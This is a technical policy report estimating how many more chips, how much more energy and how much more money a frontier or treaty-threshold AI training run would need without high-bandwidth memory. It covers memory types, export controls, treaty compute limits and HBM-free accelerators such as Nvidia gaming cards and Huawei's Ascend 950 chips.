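# Estimating the cost and energy penalty of a frontier AI training run without high-bandwidth memory

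## What high-bandwidth memory does and why treaty designers watch it

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory made of several chips stacked on top of one another and mounted beside a processor in the same package. Nearly all the chips used to train large AI models have it, and three firms make almost all of it. The United States has restricted HBM exports to China since December 2024, and some people who draft international agreements on AI rely on HBM as one way inspectors could track new AI chips.

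Millions of phones, laptops and gaming computers use other kinds of memory, though, and a chip can do the arithmetic of AI training with any of them. So a state that wanted to train a large model in breach of an agreement could try to do it without HBM. It would need some mix of extra chips, power, energy, money and time. The larger that penalty, the more a treaty can rely on HBM controls.

### Training runs, accelerators and the trip to memory

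A large language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a training run is the process that sets them. Software feeds the model a batch of text, has it predict each next word, and measures the errors. It then works backwards through the model to find how much each weight contributed to the errors, and adjusts every weight a little. It repeats this for many thousands of batches. Nearly all of this work is matrix multiplication. People measure the size of a run by counting the multiplications and additions, known as floating-point operations or FLOP.

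An accelerator is a chip built for large amounts of simple arithmetic, and the best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) explains the tradeoff: an ordinary processor core can handle a wide range of complicated instructions, while an accelerator devotes its silicon to enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions.

The weights and intermediate results mostly do not fit next to the arithmetic units, so the chip stores them in memory and has to fetch them. Nvidia rates its H100, a standard accelerator since 2022, at 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. Patel and colleagues give its memory as 80 gigabytes and its bandwidth as 3 terabytes per second. At these rates, the chip can do about 330 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. If the software uses each fetched number only once or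 twice, the arithmetic units sit idle almost all the time.

How often the software reuses each number depends on the job. In training, a batch contains many words, and the chip can use one fetched weight for a large share of them. But when a finished model generates text, the chip has to read all the weights, plus the stored data on the conversation so far, for every new word, which is why Patel and colleagues count most text generation as limited by memory bandwidth. Developers now follow the first phase of training with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes large amounts of text and learns from a grade on the result, so part of a modern training run uses memory the way text generation does.

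The usual case for HBM rests on this idle time. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that no company working at scale could tolerate GPUs that spend 90 percent of their time waiting for slow memory. CSIS used the 90 percent figure as an illustration and did not measure it. The figure may be close for text generation, but how long GPUs would wait during training is an open question, and much of the cost of doing without HBM depends on the answer.

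### Five places to put the memory

Bandwidth is the number of wires multiplied by the speed of each wire, and HBM gets its bandwidth from having many wires. According to Patel and colleagues, an HBM3E stack has more than 1,000 wires to the adjacent processor, each of which can carry signals at a modest speed. Neither a circuit board nor the ordinary base of a chip package can fit that many wires into so small a space. The processor and the memory stacks therefore sit together on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon or organic material with very fine wiring. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, calls its version CoWoS, and this is what people usually mean by "advanced packaging" for AI chips.

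The stack is also difficult to make. It holds 8 or 12 layers of DRAM (the standard kind of working memory, which stores each bit as a charge on a tiny capacitor) on top of one layer of logic. Power and data travel through vertical metal connections called through-silicon vias, or TSVs, which take up room. Patel and colleagues compare two SK Hynix products and find that the firm's DDR4, an ordinary computer memory, packs 85 percent more bits into each square millimetre than its HBM3. Manufacturers build upwards because the wires to the processor have to be short, so the stacks must touch its edge, and only two of its four sides are free for them.

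GDDR, or graphics memory, uses separate DRAM chips that sit on the circuit board around the processor, as on a gaming card. Each chip has only 32 data lines, but each line runs several times faster than an HBM line, which makes up some of the difference in bandwidth. This design doesn't need an interposer, TSVs or stacked chips.

LPDDR is the low-power DRAM used in phones, laptops and now some accelerators. It also sits on the board, or on the processor's package, and designers combine several of its 16-line channels. Its lines run slower than GDDR's, so its bandwidth is modest, but it draws little power and designers can attach a lot of it cheaply.

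SRAM sits inside the processor die, among the arithmetic units. Because data never leaves the silicon, designers can make the connection as wide as they like, and SRAM is the fastest memory on this list. But it takes up more area than DRAM, because an SRAM cell normally needs six transistors to hold one bit, while a DRAM cell needs one transistor and a capacitor. A die of ordinary size has space for hundreds of megabytes of SRAM at most, compared with the H100's 80 gigabytes of HBM.

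Stacked conventional DRAM is the least familiar of the five. The manufacturer bonds ordinary DRAM directly above or below the processor die, so the connections can run vertically across the whole face of the chip instead of crowding along its edges. This gives a very wide and very short path without HBM stacks, but it puts the memory against the hottest part of the system, and DRAM tolerates heat badly. Assembly is also difficult. One way to join the layers is hybrid bonding, which eliminates the usual solder bumps, but Patel and colleagues describe acceptable yields from its die-to-wafer form as extremely hard to reach even with two layers. A design without HBM may therefore still need advanced packaging, though one that uses GDDR or LPDDR can avoid it.

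### Three suppliers and an export ban

SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the HBM market. Counterpoint, a market research firm, estimates that SK Hynix had 50 percent of the market and Samsung 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to SamMobile (2026), a news site that follows Samsung. That leaves 17 percent for Micron and everyone else. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) organises its supply figures around the same three companies.

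A buyer who gives up HBM still depends mostly on these three firms. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* puts their share of the market for all DRAM at 87 percent in the same quarter. The DRAM market differs from the HBM market in who holds the rest. CXMT, a Chinese maker, had 10 percent, up from 4 percent a year before, so a Chinese buyer of ordinary DRAM has a large domestic supplier.

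HBM and ordinary DRAM come off the same production lines (Jishnu and Ansari, 2026, *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher*). To convert a line to HBM, a manufacturer has to add tools that etch, fill and expose the TSVs, and then master the stacking. The extra equipment and skill are scarce, so a government that wants to keep HBM scarce has to control the tools as well as the product.

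American export rules in 2022 and 2023 restricted advanced processors but largely exempted HBM, and CSIS describes how Chinese firms kept buying it in massive volumes. Huawei, which designs its own accelerators, got most of its supply from Samsung. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, extended the controls to HBM. The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, and exporters had to comply with its HBM provisions from 31 December. The Bureau said that advanced AI models need the memory capacity and bandwidth HBM provides, and that such models can serve military, intelligence and surveillance purposes.

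Exporters now need a licence to sell advanced HBM to China, Macau and the other countries on an American list of 24, or to any company headquartered in one of them, and officials refuse applications by default. Two of the three suppliers, Samsung and SK Hynix, are Korean, so the controls also had to cover goods made abroad. They do this through the foreign direct product rule, under which the US claims authority over where the Korean companies' chips go because they are made with American equipment. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), a law firm's summary, confirms that the rule covers foreign-made stacks on this basis.

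Published accounts give different thresholds for the export control on HBM. The control is based on bandwidth density, which is a stack's bandwidth divided by its area. Its text, reproduced in ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*, covers all stacks above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, while CSIS puts the threshold for the country-wide ban at 3.3. Both figures are probably right. The government's own notice, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024), mentions a licence exception for HBM, and CSIS explains that the older HBM2 generation can still go to China under tight conditions on who uses it and for what. Stacks between the two figures would then fall under the licence requirement but could qualify for the exception.

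The ban covers only loose stacks of HBM. A processor with HBM already attached may still go to China if its computing power stays under a separate limit. Patel and colleagues reported in August 2025 that a network of companies was shipping HBM into the country in this form so that buyers could desolder and reuse it. The US government has since turned its attention to rented computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a November 2026 rule on foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies. The rule applies to the processors but leaves out the entry for HBM, which remains a separate control.

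### What treaty proposals count

An export control only has to slow a rival down, but an agreement that forbids large training runs has to give each side confidence that the other is not secretly conducting one, which requires knowing where the chips are.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres, because developers may learn to spread one run over many sites, a hidden site may be hard to find, and the supply chain for AI chips is narrow enough to watch. To reduce inspectors' work, they also suggest separating "AI chips" from other chips, as American export controls do, and excluding data centres without AI chips.

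*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) splits enforcement into three tasks: stopping the misuse of chips already under monitoring, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding hidden old chips. The second task rests on four bottlenecks in chip production. Only three firms make HBM, only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC dominates advanced packaging and makes almost all advanced processors. Koopmanschap and Barten judge tracking feasible because there are so few factories to watch, and if it failed, the parties could halt production outright.

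An accelerator with GDDR or LPDDR on an ordinary board avoids two of those four bottlenecks, the HBM and the packaging. The other two still apply if it needs a leading-edge processor die, so the scheme loses some redundancy but does not fail. Koopmanschap and Barten limit their analysis to AI accelerators, excluding consumer GPUs and ordinary processors, and leave to later research whether such chips could support a violation. This leaves a gap, because consumer GPUs, which use GDDR, are the most widely available HBM-free hardware in the world.

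*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach that suits this purpose better. Its draft agreement prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring from 10^22. Other proposals set much higher limits. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the four drafts with an outright ceiling on training set it between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. To make its limit enforceable, the agreement also bans any "covered chip cluster" outside monitored facilities. A cluster is covered if it exceeds 16 H100s in either computing capacity or accelerator memory (1,280 gigabytes). At full rated speed, 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and real runs fall well short of rated speed.

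That definition does not depend on the type of memory. Scher and colleagues say that HBM matters less than operations per second, and they count as "AI chips" hardware that was designed for other uses but can be effectively repurposed. Forty-one graphics cards with 32 gigabytes of GDDR each would exceed the memory limit. A cluster of SRAM chips would rarely exceed it because each chip has so little memory, but the limit on computing capacity would apply instead.

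So on paper the definition covers HBM-free hardware, but it can only be applied to a cluster that somebody has already found. The tracking meant to prevent hidden clusters works best on chips that pass through a few known factories. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the use of thousands of high-end AI chips over several months. It lists as a separate goal the assurance that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of AI chips. That assurance would be harder to give if a state built its cluster from graphics cards or phone memory, because there would be fewer records to trace.

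Whether a state would attempt a forbidden training run without HBM depends on how much more it would cost. If the run took fifty times as many chips and fifty times the electricity, hardly anyone could afford it, and the site would be enormous. If it took only twice as many chips, a determined government could accept the extra expense, and a treaty that relied on HBM would offer little protection. Estimating which case is closer to the truth requires comparing a specific training run with HBM to the same run with each alternative kind of memory, in chips, power, energy, money and time.

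## Setting the target run, the reference system and the penalty ratios

The comparison starts from the amount of arithmetic in the run, because that stays the same whichever memory the chips use. For a "dense" model, in which every weight helps to process every piece of text, a simple formula gives a good approximation:

training compute in FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and fragments of words that it trains on. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. When the model predicts the next token, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass then takes about 4 FLOP, because it calculates how the error depends both on each weight and on the values that entered each layer. Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training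 took roughly 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which most of the weights sit in separate groups and each token passes through only a few of the groups. For these models the formula uses only the active parameters, meaning those that a given token uses. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, needs about as much arithmetic per token as a dense model with 50 billion. But it needs far more memory for the same FLOP because all trillion parameters must be stored, which makes it harder to do without HBM.

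In reinforcement learning, generating rollouts (the text the model is trained on) takes only about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, since there is no backward pass until the software grades the result. However, chips run far below their rated speed during generation, so rollouts take more chip time than their FLOP count implies.

A second formula turns the arithmetic into a number of chips:

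chips = training compute / (peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. Engineers call it model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU.

The two formulas give similar results for a small real run. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports training a model of about 2 billion parameters on RTX 5090s, Nvidia gaming cards with GDDR memory. In the first phase, 24 cards processed 439 billion tokens in 10.4 days, at a median of 238 trillion operations per second each. The formula based on parameters and tokens gives 5.3 × 10^21 FLOP for that phase, and the one based on the number of cards, their speed and the training time gives 5.1 × 10^21.

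### Two targets

The frontier target in this report is a training run of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This is the estimate for xAI's Grok 4, the largest known training run according to Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models. The estimate is at least a year old, since it already appeared as the record in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). Epoch AI based it on xAI's public statements, which it describes as often vague, and considers it significantly uncertain.

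Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026), the Italian version of a New York Times article, gives a newer and larger figure, almost 10^27 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but warns that such figures are estimates because the big companies don't give details. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, and Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives a duration of 90 to 120 days. Each of these Blackwell chips can do about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 100,000 of them at 40 percent utilisation would reach 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, which roughly agrees with the estimate. This supports the estimate less than it seems to, because whoever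 made it may have started from the same chip count.

The Grok 4 figure is still the better target, mainly because Epoch AI has published its calculations. Using Astra instead would double the totals but hardly change the ratios. Epoch AI puts recent frontier training at around 10^26, so a target of 5 × 10^26 is near the top of the range, though it won't stay there long because training compute is growing about fivefold a year.

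Estimates for most closed models are even rougher. Epoch AI, for example, puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, based on remarks about what it cost. All these numbers cover only the final training run, as Epoch AI points out in comparing GPT-5 with its predecessor. They leave out earlier experiments and failed attempts, which a state working in secret would also have to pay for unless it could copy somebody else's recipe.

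The treaty target is 10^24 FLOP, the level above which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues prohibits training. They deliberately set it low, arguing that nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous and that a ceiling set too high could do enormous harm. By their estimates, several good models are just above it, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. They also cite a trend in which the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continued for three years, a run at the threshold could match one that takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today, which is one reason their draft restricts research as well as chips.

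The frontier run is 500 times as large as the run at the treaty threshold, so the same penalty can have very different consequences for each. If training without HBM took five times as many chips, the frontier run would need about 730,000, more than most governments could buy or hide, while the run at the treaty threshold would need about 1,500.

### The reference system

The reference accelerator is Nvidia's H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster HBM. Luo and colleagues list it at 989.5 trillion operations per second in BF16, the 16-bit number format common in training. Although the H200 is no longer Nvidia's newest chip, its figures are well documented. TSMC also makes it on much the same process as Nvidia's current GDDR cards, so a comparison between them has one fewer difference to account for.

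A 100-day run is realistic. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and the reported time for Astra is similar. At 40 percent utilisation, one H200 does 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), so dividing the run's total FLOP by that figure gives the number of H200s needed.

| | Frontier target | Treaty target |
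|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| H200s for 100 days | about 146,000 | about 292 |
| Board power | 102 MW | 0.2 MW |
| Energy at the boards | 246 GWh | 0.49 GWh |

Even the smaller cluster has 18 times the computing capacity that the draft agreement would allow outside monitored sites. A cluster at that limit would need two years at full speed, or five years at 40 percent utilisation.

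The 40 percent comes from large clusters with HBM. *Tessera* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the software that Alibaba Cloud uses to train its Qwen models on 4,096 to 12,288 GPUs, and reports 39 percent on a trillion-parameter model. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) cites 41 percent for Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s, falling to 38 percent in the stage that used much longer texts. Its own benchmarks of the same model reach around 54 percent on 576 to 2,304 H100s. Those benchmarks ran on Nvidia's own cluster, where conditions are more favorable than in a production run, so 40 percent seems the fairer choice.

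But none of these clusters has close to 146,000 chips, and utilisation may fall as clusters grow. If utilisation were 30 percent at that size, the reference system would need 195,000 H200s. Every penalty would then be a quarter smaller than estimated here, provided the HBM-free cluster's utilisation did not also fall.

The energy figure in the table covers only the accelerators at their rated power of 700 watts. Epoch AI's carbon estimate for Grok 4 is 154,000 tonnes at 0.49 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, which implies about 314 GWh for a run of the same size. Patel and Nishball count everything up to the utility meter and get 8.8 joules per token for Llama 3 405B, equivalent to about 500 GWh for the frontier target. The total energy may therefore be 1.3 to 2 times the accelerators' energy. For the ratios, which equipment is counted matters less than counting the same equipment for both systems.

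### From totals to ratios

A penalty ratio is the figure for the HBM-free system divided by the figure for the reference. For two clusters that do the same run in the same time, the compute and the seconds cancel, leaving:

chip ratio = (reference peak × reference utilisation) / (alternative peak × alternative utilisation)

The energy ratio is the chip ratio times the ratio of the alternative's power per chip to the reference's. If both runs last equally long, this is also the ratio of their total power.

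Luo and colleagues list the RTX 5090, for example, at 209.5 trillion BF16 operations per second and 575 watts. If it reached the same utilisation as the H200, the chip ratio would be 4.7 and the energy ratio 3.9. A large part of the memory penalty depends on whether the RTX 5090 can reach that utilisation.

Cost needs one more step, because hardware and electricity scale differently. If hardware makes up a share *s* of what the reference run costs, then

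cost ratio = *s* × chip ratio × price ratio + (1 − *s*) × energy ratio

where the price ratio compares one alternative chip with one reference chip, both with their share of the network and host computers. This can come out below 1 even when the chip ratio is well above it, if the alternative chips are cheap enough.

Unlike the other quantities, the length of the run is something the state can choose. With a chip ratio of 4, it could run four times as many chips as the reference for 100 days, twice as many for 200 days, or the same number for 400 days. The total arithmetic and most of the electricity use are the same in each case, but a longer run needs a smaller site and gives inspectors more time to find it. A slow run also loses value while it goes on. On the threefold annual trend that Scher and colleagues cite, a rival who started a year later could get the same result with a third of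 the compute.

### Why the chips differ

A chip ratio of 4.7 is easy to misread as the price of giving up HBM. In fact several causes multiply together:

chip ratio = memory × manufacturing process × product restrictions × software

**Memory** is the factor that HBM controls can affect. Slower memory leaves the arithmetic units idle for longer, and smaller memory forces engineers to divide the model among more chips, which then spend longer exchanging data. Both effects lower utilisation. In principle, one could measure this factor by replacing an H200's HBM with GDDR and putting the same effort into the software. Nobody sells that chip, so the factor has to be estimated from other evidence.

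**Manufacturing process** matters for a state that cannot buy from TSMC. Older processes fit fewer transistors on each square millimetre, and each transistor uses more energy. The resulting chips are slower even with the best HBM attached, so this part of the penalty comes from controls on factories and lithography machines.

**Product restrictions** are limits that a manufacturer builds into a cheaper product, often to protect sales of a more expensive one. Luo and colleagues report that the RTX 5090's matrix units run at half their real speed when they add up results in 32-bit precision, as training normally requires. This accounts for a factor of 2 in the gap between the RTX 5090 and the H200. The RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with the same chip design and kind of memory, reaches 503.8 trillion operations per second. Most of the remaining gap between the RTX 5090 and the H200 probably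 reflects the chip area used for graphics, which also counts as a product restriction because it is Nvidia's choice.

Some restrictions exist only in software. Nvidia's driver stops gaming cards from sending data directly to each other, so the data has to go through the host computer's memory. Luo and colleagues used a modified driver to raise the one-way speed between cards from 31.5 to 56 gigabytes per second. They warn that the vendor doesn't support such changes, but this probably wouldn't deter a government that is already breaking a treaty.

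**Software** covers the skill and time engineers have put into a given chip. Patel and Nishball report that utilisation in training a GPT-3-sized model on 128 H100s rose from 34 to 54 percent during 2024, with no change in the hardware. Hu and colleagues got 20 to 33 percent more throughput than Alibaba's previous production system, also from software alone. A new chip with immature software can therefore look more than a third slower than it will a year later.

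Which causes apply depends on how the state gets its chips. Smuggled gaming cards are made on TSMC's process but carry Nvidia's restrictions. A state that designs its own chips avoids those restrictions but may have to use an older process and new software. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that such a state faces factors of 1.3 for memory, 2 for process, 1 for restrictions and 1.5 for software. The product is 3.9, so the frontier run needs 570,000 chips. If the state could get all the HBM it wanted, the ratio would fall to 3 and the run would need 439,000 chips. The full 3.9 determines the state's cost, so it is the ratio to use when estimating whether the state would go ahead. But HBM controls account only for the factor of 1.3, and a treaty designer who attributed all 3.9 to them would badly overestimate their effect.

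The causes also interact, so the penalty cannot be split exactly between them. The H200 can do about 206 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its memory. The RTX 5090 can do only about 116 because its arithmetic is so slow, and it therefore depends less on fast memory than the H200 does. Without the half-speed limit it could do about 233, and the same GDDR would hold it back more, so the limit hides part of the slowdown from slow memory.

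### Errors that distort the ratios

Since 2020 Nvidia's data-centre chips have had a mode that skips half the multiplications when two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Data sheets often list the speed in this "sparse" mode, which is double the normal speed, but developers hardly ever train large models from scratch in it. The H200's sparse 16-bit speed is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Dividing that by the RTX 5090's normal speed gives a chip ratio of 9.4 instead of 4.7.

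The H200's dense speed in FP8, an 8-bit format that uses half as many bits per number as BF16, is also 1,979. Comparing one chip in FP8 with the other in BF16 therefore also distorts the ratio, and can make it too high or too low. The ratio is again 9.4 with only the H200 in FP8, and 2.4 with only the RTX 5090 in FP8. *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) avoids this problem by using 16-bit speeds throughout, to match how OpenAI trained GPT-4.

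Utilisation can be misstated in the same way when a run mixes number formats. Luo and colleagues did 72 percent of their arithmetic in FP8 and the rest in BF16, and reached 238 trillion operations per second per card. That is 57 percent of the card's FP8 peak but 114 percent of its BF16 peak, which is impossible as a utilisation figure. They weight the two peaks by the share of work in each format and get 73 percent.

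FP8 doubles a chip's peak throughput over BF16, but it does not double training speed. It made their training of a 1.7-billion-parameter model 1.36 times as fast. In Patel and Nishball's benchmarks on Llama 3 405B, utilisation was 43 percent in FP8 against 54 percent in BF16, which makes FP8 about 1.6 times as fast. An H200 cluster running in FP8 could therefore use over a third fewer chips. The reference here stays in BF16, which is fair if the alternative chip would gain as much from FP8. For chips with no 8-bit mode, it understates the penalty. Scher and colleagues price their runs at 50 percent utilisation in FP8, so they would reach a larger penalty for those chips.

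The generation of the chip can matter more than its memory. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, does 312 trillion BF16 operations per second, less than a third of the H200's speed, though both have HBM. Against an A100, the RTX 5090 has a chip ratio of 1.5 at equal utilisation, which makes the penalty for giving up HBM look small. Against the Blackwell chips that trained Astra, the ratio is about 12. The Blackwell comparison shows how far a treaty-breaker would trail the best-equipped company, but much of that ratio is unrelated to memory.

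## Choosing the accelerators to cost

Calculating the ratios requires each alternative chip's peak speed, and later steps also require its memory, its links to other chips and its power. Many chips without HBM are on sale or in development, but only a few are worth costing, because some have yet to ship, some are designed for running finished models, and for many the only figures are the maker's own claims. The table covers the chips that have enough figures for the estimate, plus the H200 as the reference.

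| Chip | BF16 | FP8 | Memory | Bandwidth | Link, one way | Power | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 (reference) | 989.5 | 1,979 | 141 GB HBM | 4.8 TB/s | 450 GB/s | 700 W | On sale |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 209.5 | 419 | 32 GB GDDR | 1.8 TB/s | 31.5 GB/s (56 with modified driver) | 575 W | On sale |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | 503.8 | 1,008 | 96 GB GDDR | 1.8 TB/s | 64 GB/s | 600 W | On sale |
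| Huawei Ascend 950PR, as announced | ~500 | 1,000 | 128 GB, type disputed | 1.6 TB/s | 1,000 GB/s | Not stated | 2026 |
| Huawei Atlas 350, the card with the 950PR | ~390 | ~780 | 112 GB, type disputed | 1.4 TB/s | Not stated | 600 W | Launched March 2026 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | ~500 | 1,000 | 144 GB HBM | 4 TB/s | 1,000 GB/s | Not stated | Late 2026 |
| Dongfang Suanxin DF1000 | 520 | Not stated | Stacked DRAM, size not stated | 6.4 TB/s | 900 GB/s, direction not stated | Not stated | Shipments expected by end of 2026 |

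Computing speeds are in trillions of dense operations per second. Huawei announced its speeds in 8-bit and 4-bit formats, so the figures with a tilde are estimates based on the assumption that speed halves each time the numbers double in length, as it does on the Nvidia chips. Manufacturers tend to advertise link speeds as the sum of both directions. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's advertised 2 terabytes per second is such a sum, so the table follows Epoch AI in halving it.

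The Nvidia figures describe products that outsiders can buy and test. The figures for Huawei's chips and the DF1000 are company claims. Customers are starting to use Huawei's chips, but the DF1000 may not have reached any customer.

### Graphics cards

The RTX 5090 has 16 separate memory chips on its circuit board. Each chip has 32 data lines, and each line carries 28 gigabits per second. Together the chips provide 1,792 gigabytes per second, more than a third of the H200's bandwidth.

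The RTX PRO 6000 has three times as much memory as the RTX 5090 because Nvidia uses 3-gigabyte chips instead of 2-gigabyte ones and puts them on both sides of the board. The chips on the back share data lines with those on the front, so the bandwidth stays the same. Epoch AI lists the card at 1.6 terabytes per second instead of 1.8, probably because Nvidia also sells a server version with slower memory.

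The RTX 5090 and PRO 6000 share a chip design, but the PRO 6000 does 2.4 times as much BF16 arithmetic, mostly because Nvidia limits the RTX 5090's matrix units to half speed. A state that designed its own GDDR accelerator would have no reason to copy that limit.

The PRO 6000 is therefore the better guide to what a training chip with GDDR could do. Memory is also more likely to limit its performance, because to run at full speed it has to do about 280 operations for each byte it fetches, more than either the H200 or the RTX 5090. An estimate based on the RTX 5090 alone would overstate the number of chips needed and understate the time they spend waiting for data from memory.

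The RTX 5090 is still worth costing because it is an ordinary consumer product and there is direct evidence that it can be used to train a model. Luo and colleagues trained their model on it from scratch with an adapted version of Megatron Core, a widely used library for training on many GPUs. They ran the main matrix multiplications in FP8 and kept sensitive values, including the master copies of the weights, in 16 or 32 bits, much as a developer would on a data-centre chip.

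### Huawei's matched pair

Huawei's Ascend 950PR and Ascend 950DT offer the best comparison for isolating the effect of memory. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a Huawei keynote speech, announced the two chips, which use the same processor die with different memory. The 950PR has 1.6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and the 950DT has 4.

Huawei intends the 950PR and 950DT for different jobs. When a model answers a question, the chip first reads the whole prompt at once (prefill), then writes the answer one token at a time (decode). Prefill reuses each weight for many tokens, so slow memory does little harm, and Xu assigns it to the 950PR along with recommendation systems. He assigns decode and training to the 950DT, so Huawei thinks training benefits from that chip's faster memory. This is some evidence for a real memory penalty, but it doesn't show how big the penalty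 is, and Huawei also has a commercial reason to steer buyers of training chips to its more expensive product.

Both chips have the same manufacturing process, arithmetic units and software, so those factors cancel out of the chip ratio and leave memory. Training the same model on both would measure the memory factor almost directly. The comparison would be imperfect because the 950DT also has more memory (144 gigabytes against 128), and Epoch AI assumes that the units shipping in 2026 have only 96.

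Xu promised the 950DT for the fourth quarter of 2026, but TrendForce's *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026) cites a Huawei executive's plan to put it on the company's cloud service in August.

The 950PR that customers can buy is weaker than the one Xu announced. It comes on a card called the Atlas 350, which TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM* (2026) lists at 1.56 quadrillion operations per second in a 4-bit format, while Xu had promised 2 quadrillion for the chip. The card also has less memory and bandwidth than he announced. Using the keynote figures would lower the estimated number of chips by 22 percent, so the card's figures are the safer basis.

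We can't rely on Huawei's claim that the Atlas 350 is about 2.8 times as fast as Nvidia's H20, a slowed-down chip for the Chinese market. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* points out that the H20 has no native 4-bit mode, so nobody can verify a comparison made in that format.

The 950PR and the RTX PRO 6000 have similar specifications. Epoch AI notes that both do about 2 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second and have about 1.6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The RTX PRO 6000 has a TSMC processor and GDDR memory. The 950PR's processor probably comes from SMIC, the leading Chinese chip manufacturer, and nobody outside Huawei knows for certain what type of memory the chip uses.

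### What kind of memory the 950PR has

Huawei's Xu described the 950PR's memory, HiBL 1.0, as a "proprietary, low-cost HBM". Much of the press also calls it HBM, including Tom's Hardware and the Chinese outlets that TrendForce cites, but these reports appear to repeat Huawei's description without checking it, so they add little evidence beyond Xu's statement.

The case for Huawei grew somewhat stronger in November 2026. A Russian news report, *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026), describes a Huawei memory design listed in the programme of ISSCC 2027, a chip design conference. The design has 4,096 data lines, twice as many as standard HBM4, and bonds a control die to a stack of five wafers without the usual solder. So Huawei does design its own stacked memory, but this design could just as well be for a later chip as for the 950DT.

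Epoch AI infers, mainly from supply, that the 950PR's memory is closer to LPDDR than to HBM. The chip was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026, when CXMT made plenty of LPDDR but far too little HBM for hundreds of thousands of accelerators. Later reports are consistent with this inference. Tom's Hardware reported in *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* that the company was still making trial quantities and might begin mass production in 2027. In late November, Downing (2026) found in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume.

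Epoch AI also points to a picture that supposedly shows the inside of the 950PR's package. The modules that look like memory sit too far from the processor dies to be HBM, which needs very short wires. The chip also has half the memory bandwidth of Huawei's older 910C, which has the same amount of memory and uses HBM.

None of this is conclusive. The picture may not be genuine. Huawei has not said where or how its memory is made, according to a Reuters report carried in The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, so an unidentified supplier could be making up the shortfall. Huawei also had a large stock of foreign HBM, though Epoch AI assigns that stock to the 910C because most of it was an older generation.

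The Standard reports that a 950DT card costs about three times as much as a 950PR card, although the processor die is the same. A gap that large makes sense if only one of the cards contains scarce HBM, which also supports Epoch AI's account.

The second clue is that the Atlas 350's memory capacity, 112 gigabytes, and bandwidth, 1.4 terabytes per second, are both exactly seven eighths of the figures Xu gave for the chip. That would fit eight equal memory modules with one switched off, each with 16 gigabytes and 200 gigabytes per second. This is only an inference from two rounded numbers, but if it is right, each module has about a sixth of the bandwidth that a single HBM3E stack can deliver.

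LPDDR or something like it therefore seems more likely than standard HBM. A custom design between the two, which Epoch AI also considers possible, would fit the evidence about as well.

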